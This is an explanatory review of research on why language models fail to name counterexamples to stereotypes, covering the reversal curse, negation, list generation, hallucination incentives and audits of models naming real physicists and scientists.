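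The length effect matters when someone asks for a counterexample, because the unusual condition is often one word, such as "female" or "African". Zhang and colleagues tried to show the effect in GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, with a variant of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that may be alive or dead in a sealed box. In their variant, the cat was dead at the start. GPT-4o correctly put the chance of finding it alive at 0% when the question was short, but answered 50% when a longer version described the box in detail. The longer version also resembled the original thought experiment more closely, so length may not have been the cause.

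### Why imbalance might have this effect

Both papers explain overshadowing as a side effect of generalisation, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. A model trained on a hundred events with the answer "Dubai" learns to answer "Dubai" and then gives the same answer for an exception.

The 2024 paper offers some direct evidence for this. The researchers measured the extent to which different training examples pushed the model's parameters in the same direction, a sign that the model is learning a shared pattern. The error rate rose and fell with this measure. It also rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and normally helps a model generalise.

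They also derived an upper limit on the model's error for the common facts:

error ≲ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of common facts and δ is the chance that the limit fails. C measures how easily the model could fit random data, and μ falls as the shared part of the request gets longer. Quadrupling m halves the last term. More common facts and longer shared text therefore make the model more reliable on the common pattern.

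The derivation supports the claim that the model learns the common pattern well, but it doesn't cover the rare facts. The experiments are the evidence that the model then applies this pattern to exceptions. The derivation also treats model size as fixed, so it can't explain why larger models would do worse.

### Whether larger models do worse

The evidence that larger models do worse is weak, though the finding would be discouraging if it held for current models, which are far larger than any in these experiments. In the 2024 paper's synthetic test, the average relative rate for Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, was 77.3% at 160 million parameters and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. The three sizes in between scored between 78% and 79%. At the most extreme ratio, the smallest Pythia model did slightly worse than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). The 7-billion-parameter models averaged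 about 90%, but they come from other families and differ from Pythia in more than size.

The result may also depend on when training stops. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design and measured the error rate throughout training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early on and then fell to 0%. Larger models reached the peak and recovered sooner, so a larger model could make more errors than a smaller one early in training and fewer later.

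Huang and colleagues traced this to the way training reduces error. Most of the total error comes from common facts at first because there are so many of them, so training mainly corrects errors on common facts. Once the model has learned them, rare facts make up more of the remaining error, and further training mainly corrects errors on those. Recovery took longer when the dataset was bigger and contained more distinct rare facts. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that large commercial models never fully recover because their training text contains an enormous number of rare facts.

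A much larger test of recall points the other way on size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of the answers automatically. For 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, they modelled the accuracy of the references as

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ F + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, F is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy improved with both size and frequency, which together explained 60% of the variation.

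Each request in that study had only one condition, the topic, so the study did not measure overshadowing. But it is relevant to the weak-recall explanation. If models name the wrong people mainly because they know too little about the right ones, larger models should make fewer such errors.

### Overridden facts and facts never learned

Most of the overshadowing experiments don't show that the model knew the fact it failed to give. The relative rate tests whether the model learned the common facts, but not whether it learned the rare ones. When Huang and colleagues trained their models for longer, the errors disappeared, which suggests that the models had not yet learned at least some of the facts they had gotten wrong.

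Zhang and colleagues argue that poor knowledge of rare things does not fully explain overshadowing, because better-known facts can also override well-known ones. Their experiments give this some support. Each set of ordinary sentences contained one rare fact, and the researchers raised the ratio of common to rare facts by adding common ones. The error rate rose with the ratio, even though the rare fact was equally well documented each time. This is the best evidence in either paper that competition between facts matters in addition to weak recall.

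This evidence is not conclusive, because the measure counts only the common answer. A model that has failed to learn the rare fact has to guess, and adding common facts makes it more likely to guess the common answer. Counting correct answers to the rare questions would help distinguish this guessing from cases where a common association overrides a fact the model has learned. The sample is also small, with only ten rare facts per subject at each ratio.

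A few cases show more clearly that a model had the fact it needed. In one GPT-3.5 example from the 2024 paper, the request was for outstanding female AI scientists. The model listed Bengio and began its description of him with "While not female", so a failure to recall his gender can't explain the error. The model could still have listed him because it failed to recall a suitable woman in AI.

Huang and colleagues found similar evidence in a 410-million-parameter model that was giving the common answer to a rare question. When they removed many of the connections between its parts, the model gave the right answer, so the information must have been there. However, they chose which connections to remove by how well the reduced model favoured the right answer, and they describe the result for selected prompts without giving a success rate.

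The controlled experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and the evidence for larger models is mostly anecdotal. Zhang and colleagues report that one of Alibaba's Qwen chat models, asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, named Bengio, who is Canadian. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was asked who wrote a paper with "scaling laws" in its title and named someone who wrote a different, famous paper on the subject. This second case involves no group or stereotype. Such cases show that large models can make these errors, but not how often they do.

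Contrastive decoding, the remedy Zhang and colleagues developed, relies on deleting a word such as "female" from the request and checking how much the model's probabilities change. They would stay much the same under overshadowing, but also if the model knew of no women in the field. Asking the model directly about the women it failed to name would be a better test.

### Requests that contain "not"

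A request for "Scots who are not drunkards" is also difficult because it contains the trait that the answer must lack. The word "drunkards" can make the model more likely to name people known for drinking, and only the word "not" counteracts this. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of overshadowing, but it can occur without a large imbalance between groups. When asked who was not a physicist known for relativity, OLMo-7B answered "Einstein", although the mention counts differed by less than a factor of two.

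Early models also had this weakness. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes some that completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". For a time, larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports a multiple-choice test in which one question asked what a beagle is not a type of, and the options were "dog" and "pigeon". Small models scored at about chance, and many model families, including GPT-3, fell below chance as they grew.

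Recent models still make these errors. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions that differed only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 61% for the model with 4 billion parameters to 37% for the one with 27 billion.

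These rates may overstate the problem for ordinary requests. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a typing mistake. The questions also rule out only one answer, while a request for a counterexample rules out everyone who has the trait.

Yoon and colleagues also examined how some open models process negation. In Gemma 3, a negation weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid", leaves active those that steer the answer towards a city, and strengthens a favoured alternative such as "Paris". When the model failed, these changes were smaller. In one component, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from about 36% to 9% in successful cases and from about 38% to 17% in failures. Models repeated their original answer despite the negation more often when they had been more confident in it. If this also holds when models name people, the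 names most strongly tied to a stereotype will be the hardest to exclude.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found stronger evidence that models override information they have processed correctly. They tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation ("An animal that is not an amphibian is a") and one without. The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but for only 45% to 58% of those with one. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often by too little to change the answer.

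The cause lay partly in the later stages of the calculation, where some components promoted words that often occur together, such as "animal", "fly" and "bird". When the researchers disabled those components in Meta's Llama 3.1, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. This resembles the stereotype explanation, in which a common association overrides a condition the model has registered. However, the result may not carry over to people's names, because the prompts were about subjects such as animals and materials, and the answers were common words.

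Zhou and colleagues also found that models handle negation mainly by representing the opposite of the negated word. For "not gas", for example, the model's middle stages promoted "solid". This should work well for "a nurse who is not a woman", because "man" is an obvious opposite. It will probably work less well for "not vain" or "not dirty", because writers rarely describe people by the absence of such traits.

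The wording of a negation also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a large difference between "not" and a negative prefix, even when the meaning was the same. A model may therefore give different names when asked for "male nurses" than when asked for "nurses who are not women", and researchers who test only the second wording could mistake trouble with "not" for the effect of a stereotype.

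## Why finding a name from a description is hard

A request such as "name a male nurse" can fail even without the word "not". Most text about a person gives the name first and the attributes afterwards. A hospital's staff page, for instance, starts with the nurse's name and then lists his ward and training. A model trained on that page learns to predict the ward from the name, but answering the request requires predicting a name from attributes.

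In a consistent set of probabilities the two directions are linked:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) / p(description)

A model could therefore find the nurse by checking how likely the description is given each name. But a language model computes p(name | description) directly. Training on the staff page mainly adjusts p(description | name), and next-token training doesn't force the two probabilities to be consistent.

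### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, so that no model could have read about them, and paired names with descriptions at random. In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in another set the description always came first. They wrote each fact in 30 ways, trained GPT-3 further on these sentences, and then asked it both for descriptions from names and for names from descriptions.

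| Order in the training text | Correct when asked for the description | Correct when asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 0.1% | 96.7% |

GPT-3 was trained on sentences that put a person's name before the description. When given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Using a larger dataset, trying other models and adding facts written in both orders did not help.

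The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For each of the 1,573 child-parent pairs this produced, they then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for the child. It named the child in only 33% of cases, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

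This second test is less conclusive, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have tuned it to avoid revealing facts about private individuals. But Llama models without such tuning showed the same gap. The test also differs from a request for a counterexample. It starts from an obscure name and has a famous answer, while "name a male nurse" starts from common words and most of the possible answers are obscure.

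The curse affects only facts that a model learned in training. When the prompt itself contained the fact, the models could reverse it.

### Recognising a name without producing it

A model that fails to produce a name may still have learned the connection. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six small chat models on the same invented celebrities and added a multiple-choice test. After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the models produced the right name from a description only 0.3% to 3.9% of the time. But they picked it out of four options 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When asked to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from one of the names in the options, but an open request for a male nurse doesn't supply any names.

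Larger models have a milder form of the same problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In a multiple-choice version, reversed questions were no harder than the others.

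Letting GPT-5 write out intermediate steps before answering, which developers call thinking, raised its recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on the rest. This narrowed the gap between them to about two points.

Obscurity hindered recall more than the direction of the question did. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the obscure pages, against 84.6% from the popular ones. This refines the weak-recall explanation, because a model may have learned about a little-known person and still fail to retrieve the name.

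These figures probably overstate how well the models can name counterexamples. Every question had a single right answer and a specific clue, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. "Male nurse" is a much vaguer clue, and most male nurses have no Wikipedia page.

Asking the model again may not help. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones but was extremely unlikely to produce it, even in 1,000 attempts.

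### Why the two directions come apart

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, connect the curse to the old neuroscience question of how a network combines information scattered across it into a single concept. They propose two causes. The first is that a model represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. The model reads the name in the early stages of its calculation and predicts it in the late ones, and nothing links the two representations. What it learns about "Mary Stone" when reading her name may therefore have no effect on how it represents her when predicting the name.

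The second proposed cause is interference between people during training. Let a and b be the model's representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that produce them. One training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

where L is the training error and η is the size of the step. The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is a correction meant for b, and it affects a to the extent that the two patterns overlap. Similar names are likely to produce overlapping patterns.

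To test this, Wang and Sun replaced the name of every person and relation with a single unique symbol, then trained ordinary transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. The training data gave many facts in both directions and others in only one. The models learned to reverse the one-direction facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first. Transformers can therefore learn reversal, but they have trouble doing it when names are made of shared pieces. When the researchers restored two-part names and used a model redesigned to handle them, it performed worse as more people shared a first or last name. The facts were synthetic and covered only six pairs of relations, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the failure in commercial models it accounts for.

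Masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model, are less prone to the reversal curse. They learn by filling in blanks at random positions, using the words on both sides. Given "John Smith is a midwife" with the name blanked out, such a model has to predict the name from the job. The same sentence doesn't train an ordinary language model to do this, because an ordinary model predicts each word only from the words before it.

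But this practice only covers a blank at the start of the sentence, whereas a question puts the description first. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain how the learning carries over. In a simplified model with one layer, a word B adds

α × Y(A, B)

to the score of the answer A. Y is the strength of the learned link from B to A, and it is the same wherever the two words stand. The weight α depends on their positions and sets how strongly the blank draws on B. Filling in the first blank strengthens Y, which the reversed sentence then uses too. The researchers also showed that the weighting in one arrangement tends to resemble the weighting in the other, though only under simplifying assumptions. Tests on two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, fitted the theory.

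Models seem to need practice at predicting the name. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained two models to fill in blanks, using the invented celebrities from 2023. BERT-Large, an older model built for this task, found the name from the description 86.4% of the time, and Gemma 3 4B did so 45.0% of the time. When the training never blanked out the names, accuracy fell to 0%. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that the training had added a second entry for each fact instead of merging the two directions.

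Models that predict the next word can partly overcome the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing only its training data. With ordinary text, however, a model gets practice at producing a name from a description mainly when writers describe the person before naming them.

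### Why the same famous names recur

Writers put the description before the name for some people. An article titled "Women in physics" gives the attributes before the name Marie Curie, and a quiz book has the question "Who was the first woman in space?" before the answer, Valentina Tereshkova. Such text trains a model to go from a description to a name, as a request for a counterexample requires, just as the description-first sentences did for the invented celebrities.

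This would explain why models can easily name a few famous counterexamples and why the same names recur. Anyone compiling a list of women physicists will probably include Curie, so each new list strengthens the link between the description and her name but does little for a lecturer who appears only on a university page. This is an inference, because none of these experiments counted the names in real lists.

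Writers rarely record the absence of some traits, such as drunkenness. Lists are little help with these traits because hardly anyone compiles a list of, for example, Scots who drink moderately.

A model that learns names from lists may learn little else about the people. After description-first training, the models that Lin and colleagues tested produced the right name 85% to 94% of the time. But they did no better than chance when they had to pick the same name from four options, and they rarely gave the right description when asked about the person by name. A model might therefore name a real woman physicist correctly and then make up her research. Naming one person correctly is also weak evidence that the model could name ten more.

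### How a model produces a list

Accuracy falls quickly when a request calls for more than the best-known names. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Wikidata, a public database, typically listed about 600 correct answers to each question. On average, Meta's Llama 65B gave 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. In another example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked directly where she was born. She represented New York in the Senate, so overshadowing may have contributed, but no stereotype was involved.

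In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) examined how two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

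In the middle layers, attention copies the subject, such as the country, to the position where the next answer will appear. The feed-forward networks then raise the scores of all three answers, including any already in the list. In the later layers, attention picks up the earlier answers and lowers their scores, and the feed-forward networks lower them further. The model then writes one of the remaining answers, and the process repeats.

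Yan and Jia studied only lists in which all three answers were correct. The models got all three right for about 70% of the countries, but for only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors. Some failures came from strict marking, which rejected "Mission: Impossible" if the answer key gave the title of a particular sequel. Others probably occurred because the artists and actors were obscure.

The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a model runs out of answers, but the mechanism suggests it. Suppose a model gives scores of 6 and 5 to the only two women it strongly associates with a field, 2 to one famous man, 1 to ending the list, and 0 to each of 50 plausible names that it has no reason to connect with the field. Writing a name lowers its score by 6. The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results,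 so a name with a score of 0 still has a small probability.

| Next entry | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 65.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Second woman | 24.3% | 70.8% | 0.6% |
| Famous man | 1.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| Any of the 50 other names | 8.2% | 23.9% | 81.3% |
| End of the list | 0.4% | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The scores of the man and the 50 names never change. Their probabilities rise because the model has already given the better answers and now suppresses them, and all the probabilities must still add up to 100%. For the third answer, each of the 50 names has a probability of only 1.6%, but together they have about 80%.

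The kind of error then depends on how the software picks the next entry. If it always picks the most likely one, it will name the famous man, who exists but isn't a woman. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it will usually write one of the 50 names, and that person may not work in the field or may not exist. Real models build names from tokens, so they can also join a common first name to a common surname and produce a full name that appears nowhere in the training text.

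### Why models invent people instead of stopping

In the example, the model could have avoided an error by ending the list. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both stages of training discourage this. For the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, they compare producing an answer with judging whether an answer is valid. Suppose that half of a set of answers are correct and half are random errors, and that an answer counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. Then

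error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of correct answers, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which the first stage tends to keep small. If the model misjudges 10% of the answers, and there are 100 correct names and 100,000 plausible wrong ones, its error rate will be at least 19.9% minus δ. The 100 correct names lower this minimum by only 0.1 percentage points.

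Misjudgements are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, the researchers derived a limit from the singleton rate s, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples. Take 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20% state a birthday that appears nowhere else. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points, and the third is about 1.5. If δ is zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

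The limit depends on how many facts the model has seen only once because they indicate how many it has never seen. If a fifth of the examples are about someone who appears only once, about a fifth of further examples would probably be about someone new, whose birthday the model could only guess. The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" every time, but its answers would then no longer match the proportions in its training text.

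The birthday limit doesn't apply directly to counterexamples, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer. However, the reversal curse suggests that counting mentions may understate the problem. A hospital may name a male nurse in twenty documents, but if his name always comes before the description, the model hasn't been trained to go from the description to the name, and it may do no better than if it had never seen the fact.

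Repetition doesn't fully protect against errors. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models often invent references to books and articles, although real ones tend to appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such facts.

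The second stage of training is supposed to correct errors, and companies have reduced hallucination considerably. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average (0.05 points) than "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

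The 2026 article shows how scoring only accuracy can penalise a more cautious model. The researchers put 4,326 short factual questions to GPT-5 and had it withhold an answer when two attempts disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the total, but correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. This is good evidence that the tests reward guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models the tests cause.

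A request for five people creates similar pressure. If a model gives two real names and adds that it can't provide more, a pass-or-fail test will probably mark the answer incomplete.

### Obscure people who fit the stereotype

These mechanisms don't depend on stereotypes. The experiments used invented celebrities, cities, songs and birthdays. An obscure female nurse should therefore be as hard to name from a description as an obscure male nurse.

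The resulting errors can still look like stereotyping. Suppose that 80% of the people in a field are men and that a model, unable to recall anyone who fits the request, names someone from the field at random. It will be right 80% of the time when a user asks for a man but only 20% of the time when a user asks for a woman, even though its recall is equally bad in both cases. Weak recall would therefore also produce higher error rates for atypical people, at least when their atypical trait is rare in the group.

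A fair comparison would need to account for these lucky guesses and for how often the training text describes each person before naming them. Stereotypes may affect that order, but not always in ways that disadvantage atypical people. Writers compile lists of women in physics but seldom of men, so a moderately known woman may be easier to find from a description than a man with the same number of mentions.

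## What audits of real names show

Several research groups have tested how well language models name real people by asking for scientists and checking the answers against publication databases. Scientists suit this test because they leave a published record even when nobody has written their biography. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) ran the test closest to a request for counterexamples. They asked 22 models for lists of 100 physicists with female names and, separately, 100 with male names. Most physicists are men, so a female physicist is non-prototypical, like a male nurse.

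Two other audits share this title. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) earlier tested six models on physicists, and Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) later tested 43 models on six disciplines. Neither team asked the models for people of a particular gender or ethnicity.

### How the physics audit worked

Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked language models to name leading physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS) and who met a criterion such as a subfield, a decade or a career stage. They instructed the models to check each name against the criterion, avoid repeats, and make the list as comprehensive as possible while keeping it accurate. They sent each request twice a day from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. They tested two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, earlier, from 7 to 16 October 2025. The others included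 models from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI, the largest with 671 billion parameters.

The researchers then looked for each name in the APS's publication records, which run from 1893 to 2020. Their main measure of accuracy was author factuality:

author factuality = different names that match an APS author / different names in the list

Two other measures describe the make-up of the list and count only the names that matched. Gender diversity runs from 0, when everyone has the same gender, to 1, when the genders have equal shares. Gender parity compares the list with the database:

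gender parity = 1 − ½ Σ |share in the list − share in the database|

The sum runs over the genders. Suppose that 12% of the physicists in the database are women and 88% are men. A list of 12 women and 88 men has a parity of 1, a list of 100 men has a parity of 0.88, and a list of 100 women has a parity of 0.12. A model can therefore do exactly what a user asks and still score very badly on parity.

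Author factuality does not measure whether a name meets the requested criterion. Richard Feynman would count as correct in a list of women because he was a real physicist who published in APS journals. A model asked for women could score 100% by listing famous men.

### Lists of 100 women

The researchers tried four gender conditions: female names, male names, gender-neutral names and an equal mix. Author factuality stayed high for male names and was lowest for female names, a drop that appeared across the models. Asking for an equal mix also lowered factuality, but by less.

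These errors differ from the ones Zhang and colleagues collected, in which OLMo-7B named Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as female AI scientists. Listing real men as women would have kept both author factuality and gender parity high. Instead, factuality fell, and parity was lowest for the lists of women, as expected when a model follows the request. The real people in those lists were therefore probably mostly women, and the fall in factuality came from names that matched nobody in the database.

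The condition on gender-neutral names had little effect on the make-up of the lists, so the models may have largely ignored it. That would be overshadowing, but it is unclear which stereotype would cause it.

Requests for physicists with names perceived as Black, and separate requests for physicists with fewer than 1,000 citations, also produced some of the lowest author factuality scores in the study. Rarity can't explain the citation result, because little-cited physicists greatly outnumber highly cited ones. More likely, the models had seen too little text about each of them, though the prompt also specified "leading" scientists, which doesn't fit well with a low citation count.

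### Running out of names

A model may be able to recall too few women physicists to fill a list of 100. For example, a hypothetical model that can reliably recall 400 physicists, 12% of whom are women, has 48 names for a list of 100 women and 352 for a list of 100 men. It can fill the men's list more than three times over but is 52 names short for the women's list, even though it recalls both groups equally well.

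What the shortage does to the scores depends on how the model fills the gap.

| What the model does after 48 women | Author factuality | Gender parity |
|---|---|---|
| Invents 52 women | 48% | 0.12 |
| Adds 52 real men | 100% | 0.64 |
| Repeats names it has already given | 100% | 0.12 |
| Ends the list | 100% | 0.12 |

The results for lists of women fit the first row best, since both factuality and parity fell. Real models probably mix these behaviours.

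The figure of 400 may be too high. When the researchers asked models for the 100 most influential physicists of any gender, about 18% of the entries were duplicates, and 86% of the different names matched a real author. A full list of 100 would then contain roughly 70 different real people. The top-five lists had almost no duplicates, and 95% of their names were real. Models therefore seem to run short of physicists to name before they reach 100, and they would run short of women sooner.

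This shortage is in what the models recall, not in the number of women in the field. Barolo and colleagues put women at 14% of the roughly 86,000 authors in condensed matter physics, the largest APS subfield. That is about 12,000 women, enough to fill 120 lists.

Stereotyping could produce the same scores. Suppose the invented model can recall 60 women, but its association between physicists and men makes it rank 12 of them below invented names. It again produces 48 real women, and its author factuality is again 48%. The finished list doesn't show whether the model never learned the missing women's names or ranked them too low.

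Shorter lists would help separate the two explanations. A model that recalls 48 women has enough names when a user asks for five, so if it still invented more women than men, a shortage of names would probably not be the reason. Espín-Noboa and Méndez applied their gender conditions only to lists of 100, because they needed long lists to measure diversity and parity reliably.

### Early-career physicists

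The same audit also included requests with conditions that weren't about gender, such as having worked in a particular decade. The researchers checked whether each name belonged to a real person and whether that person met the condition. The table gives the averages across models.

| Request | Name matches a real physicist | Person meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physics | 90% | 59% |
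| Physics education research | 82% | 48% |
| Active in the 1950s | 97% | 77% |
| Active in the 2000s | 89% | 77% |
| Early-career | 73% | 15% |
| Senior | 90% | 80% |

The largest difference is between early-career and senior physicists. The researchers counted people as early-career if their publications spanned ten years or less, as senior if they spanned 20 years or more, and as neither if they fell in between.

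The models changed their answers when asked for early-career people, but mostly failed to find people who met that condition. Early-career lists had much higher gender diversity than senior lists (0.87 against 0.64), and the career profiles of the people on them were far less alike (0.19 against 0.57 on a similarity measure). The 15% alone doesn't show whether the models responded to the condition, because if a model gave the same list for both requests and 80% of the people on it were senior, at most 20% could be early-career.

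Early-career physicists are common, so scarcity can't explain the failure. But they have published little, and other people have written little about them, which fits weak recall well. The low factuality of the women's lists therefore needs no special explanation involving gender, although this doesn't rule one out.

The comparison between subfields is harder to interpret because the fields differ in size as well as in their share of women. The models did worse on physics education research than on condensed matter, even though women make up 32% of authors in physics education, more than twice their share in condensed matter. But Barolo and colleagues count only about 1,000 authors in physics education, against 86,000 in condensed matter, and a small field gives a model fewer people of any gender to learn about.

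### Fame matters more than gender in the twin requests

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also asked for "statistical twins", physicists whose publication record and research topics resemble those of a given person. 81% of the names were real for the famous woman and 87% for the famous man, compared with 69% for the little-known woman and 62% for the little-known man. Fame made a larger difference than gender, and the gender difference changed direction. Each figure is based on only one reference person, so the gender differences may be due more to those four people than to gender.

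Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, tested the effect of prominence on a much larger scale. They chose 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions, half from the most-cited quarter of their group and half from the least-cited quarter. They then gave three models without web search (DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B) each researcher's name and field and asked for their coauthors.

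Their score was the share of a researcher's known coauthors that the model produced:

score = known coauthors whose surnames appear in the answer / all known coauthors

The models recovered coauthors at least about twice as well for highly cited researchers as for little-cited ones. Kalhor and Mashhadi attribute this to reference lists, which repeat a paper's authors together each time someone cites it. The names of a highly cited researcher's coauthors therefore appear many times in a model's training data. DeepSeek R1, the largest of the three models, had the highest scores, which is also consistent with memorization.

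The pattern had exceptions. Highly cited researchers had no significant advantage in clinical medicine, in sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1, or in North Africa for Mixtral.

The test was lenient in some respects. It excluded answers in which the model said it couldn't help and coauthor lists with no support in the databases, so the worst failures don't count. It also didn't penalise invented coauthors listed beside real ones. And because it compared only surnames and accepted approximate matches, "Wang" would count as "Yang". Kalhor and Mashhadi also gave the model a name, whereas a request for a counterexample requires the model to produce one. The study is still fairly strong evidence that models know less about less-cited people, because the researchers deliberately sampled both more-cited and less-cited people in every discipline and region.

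### Errors in the matching

A name that matches nobody in the APS records may still belong to a real physicist who published only in other journals or started publishing after the records end in 2020. The 2020 cutoff mainly affects young researchers. A physicist who published a first paper in 2021 was early-career when the audit took place, but the audit would count them as nonexistent. Some of the gap between 73% for early-career physicists and 90% for senior ones could therefore come from the database.

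The matching can also count an invented name as real, because it allows for differences in spelling. The researchers compared full names, first names, middle names and surnames, producing nine similarity scores for each pair of names, and accepted a match if at least five were high enough. A name that matched several authors still counted as real. The APS records contain 468,090 authors, so an invented name made of a common first name and a common surname has a good chance of resembling one of them.

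Accidental matches could make lists of men look more accurate than they are. The records contain far more men than women, so an invented male name is more likely to resemble a real one by accident. Even if a model invented men and women at the same rate, author factuality would be higher for men. The researchers did not measure this effect, and it may be small, but it works in the same direction as their main result.

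Accidental matches could also explain part of the failure with career stages. If a model invents a young physicist whose name resembles that of a professor with a 30-year record, the name counts as real and the person as too senior.

The guesses about gender introduce fewer errors. The researchers used a program that looks up first names in a dictionary of more than 40,000. Barolo and colleagues checked it against 460 authors whose gender they had established from online profiles. It correctly identified 98% of the women and 90% of the men, and almost everyone it labelled as a woman was one. Author factuality doesn't depend on these labels, so wrong guesses cannot have caused the low scores for lists of women.

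The labels matter more for estimating how many women a field has, because the software leaves many names unclassified. In the data that Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues used, 28% of physicists had no gender label. Those labelled as women make up 16.9% of all the physicists, but 23.6% of those with a label. Using these percentages instead of 12% in the invented example would give the model 68 or 94 women to draw on, rather than 48.

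Ethnicity is much harder to infer from a name. In the test by Barolo and colleagues, the software identified 99% of the Asian authors, but only 65% of the white authors and 63% of the Black authors. It left the rest unclassified and never assigned anyone to the wrong ethnic group. People also disagree about ethnicity. Two annotators in the study by Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues labelled 100 names and agreed on 64. For 14 of the other 36, one chose Black and the other chose white. Any figure for the ethnic make-up of a list of physicists deserves considerable caution, particularly for Black researchers.

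### Refusals

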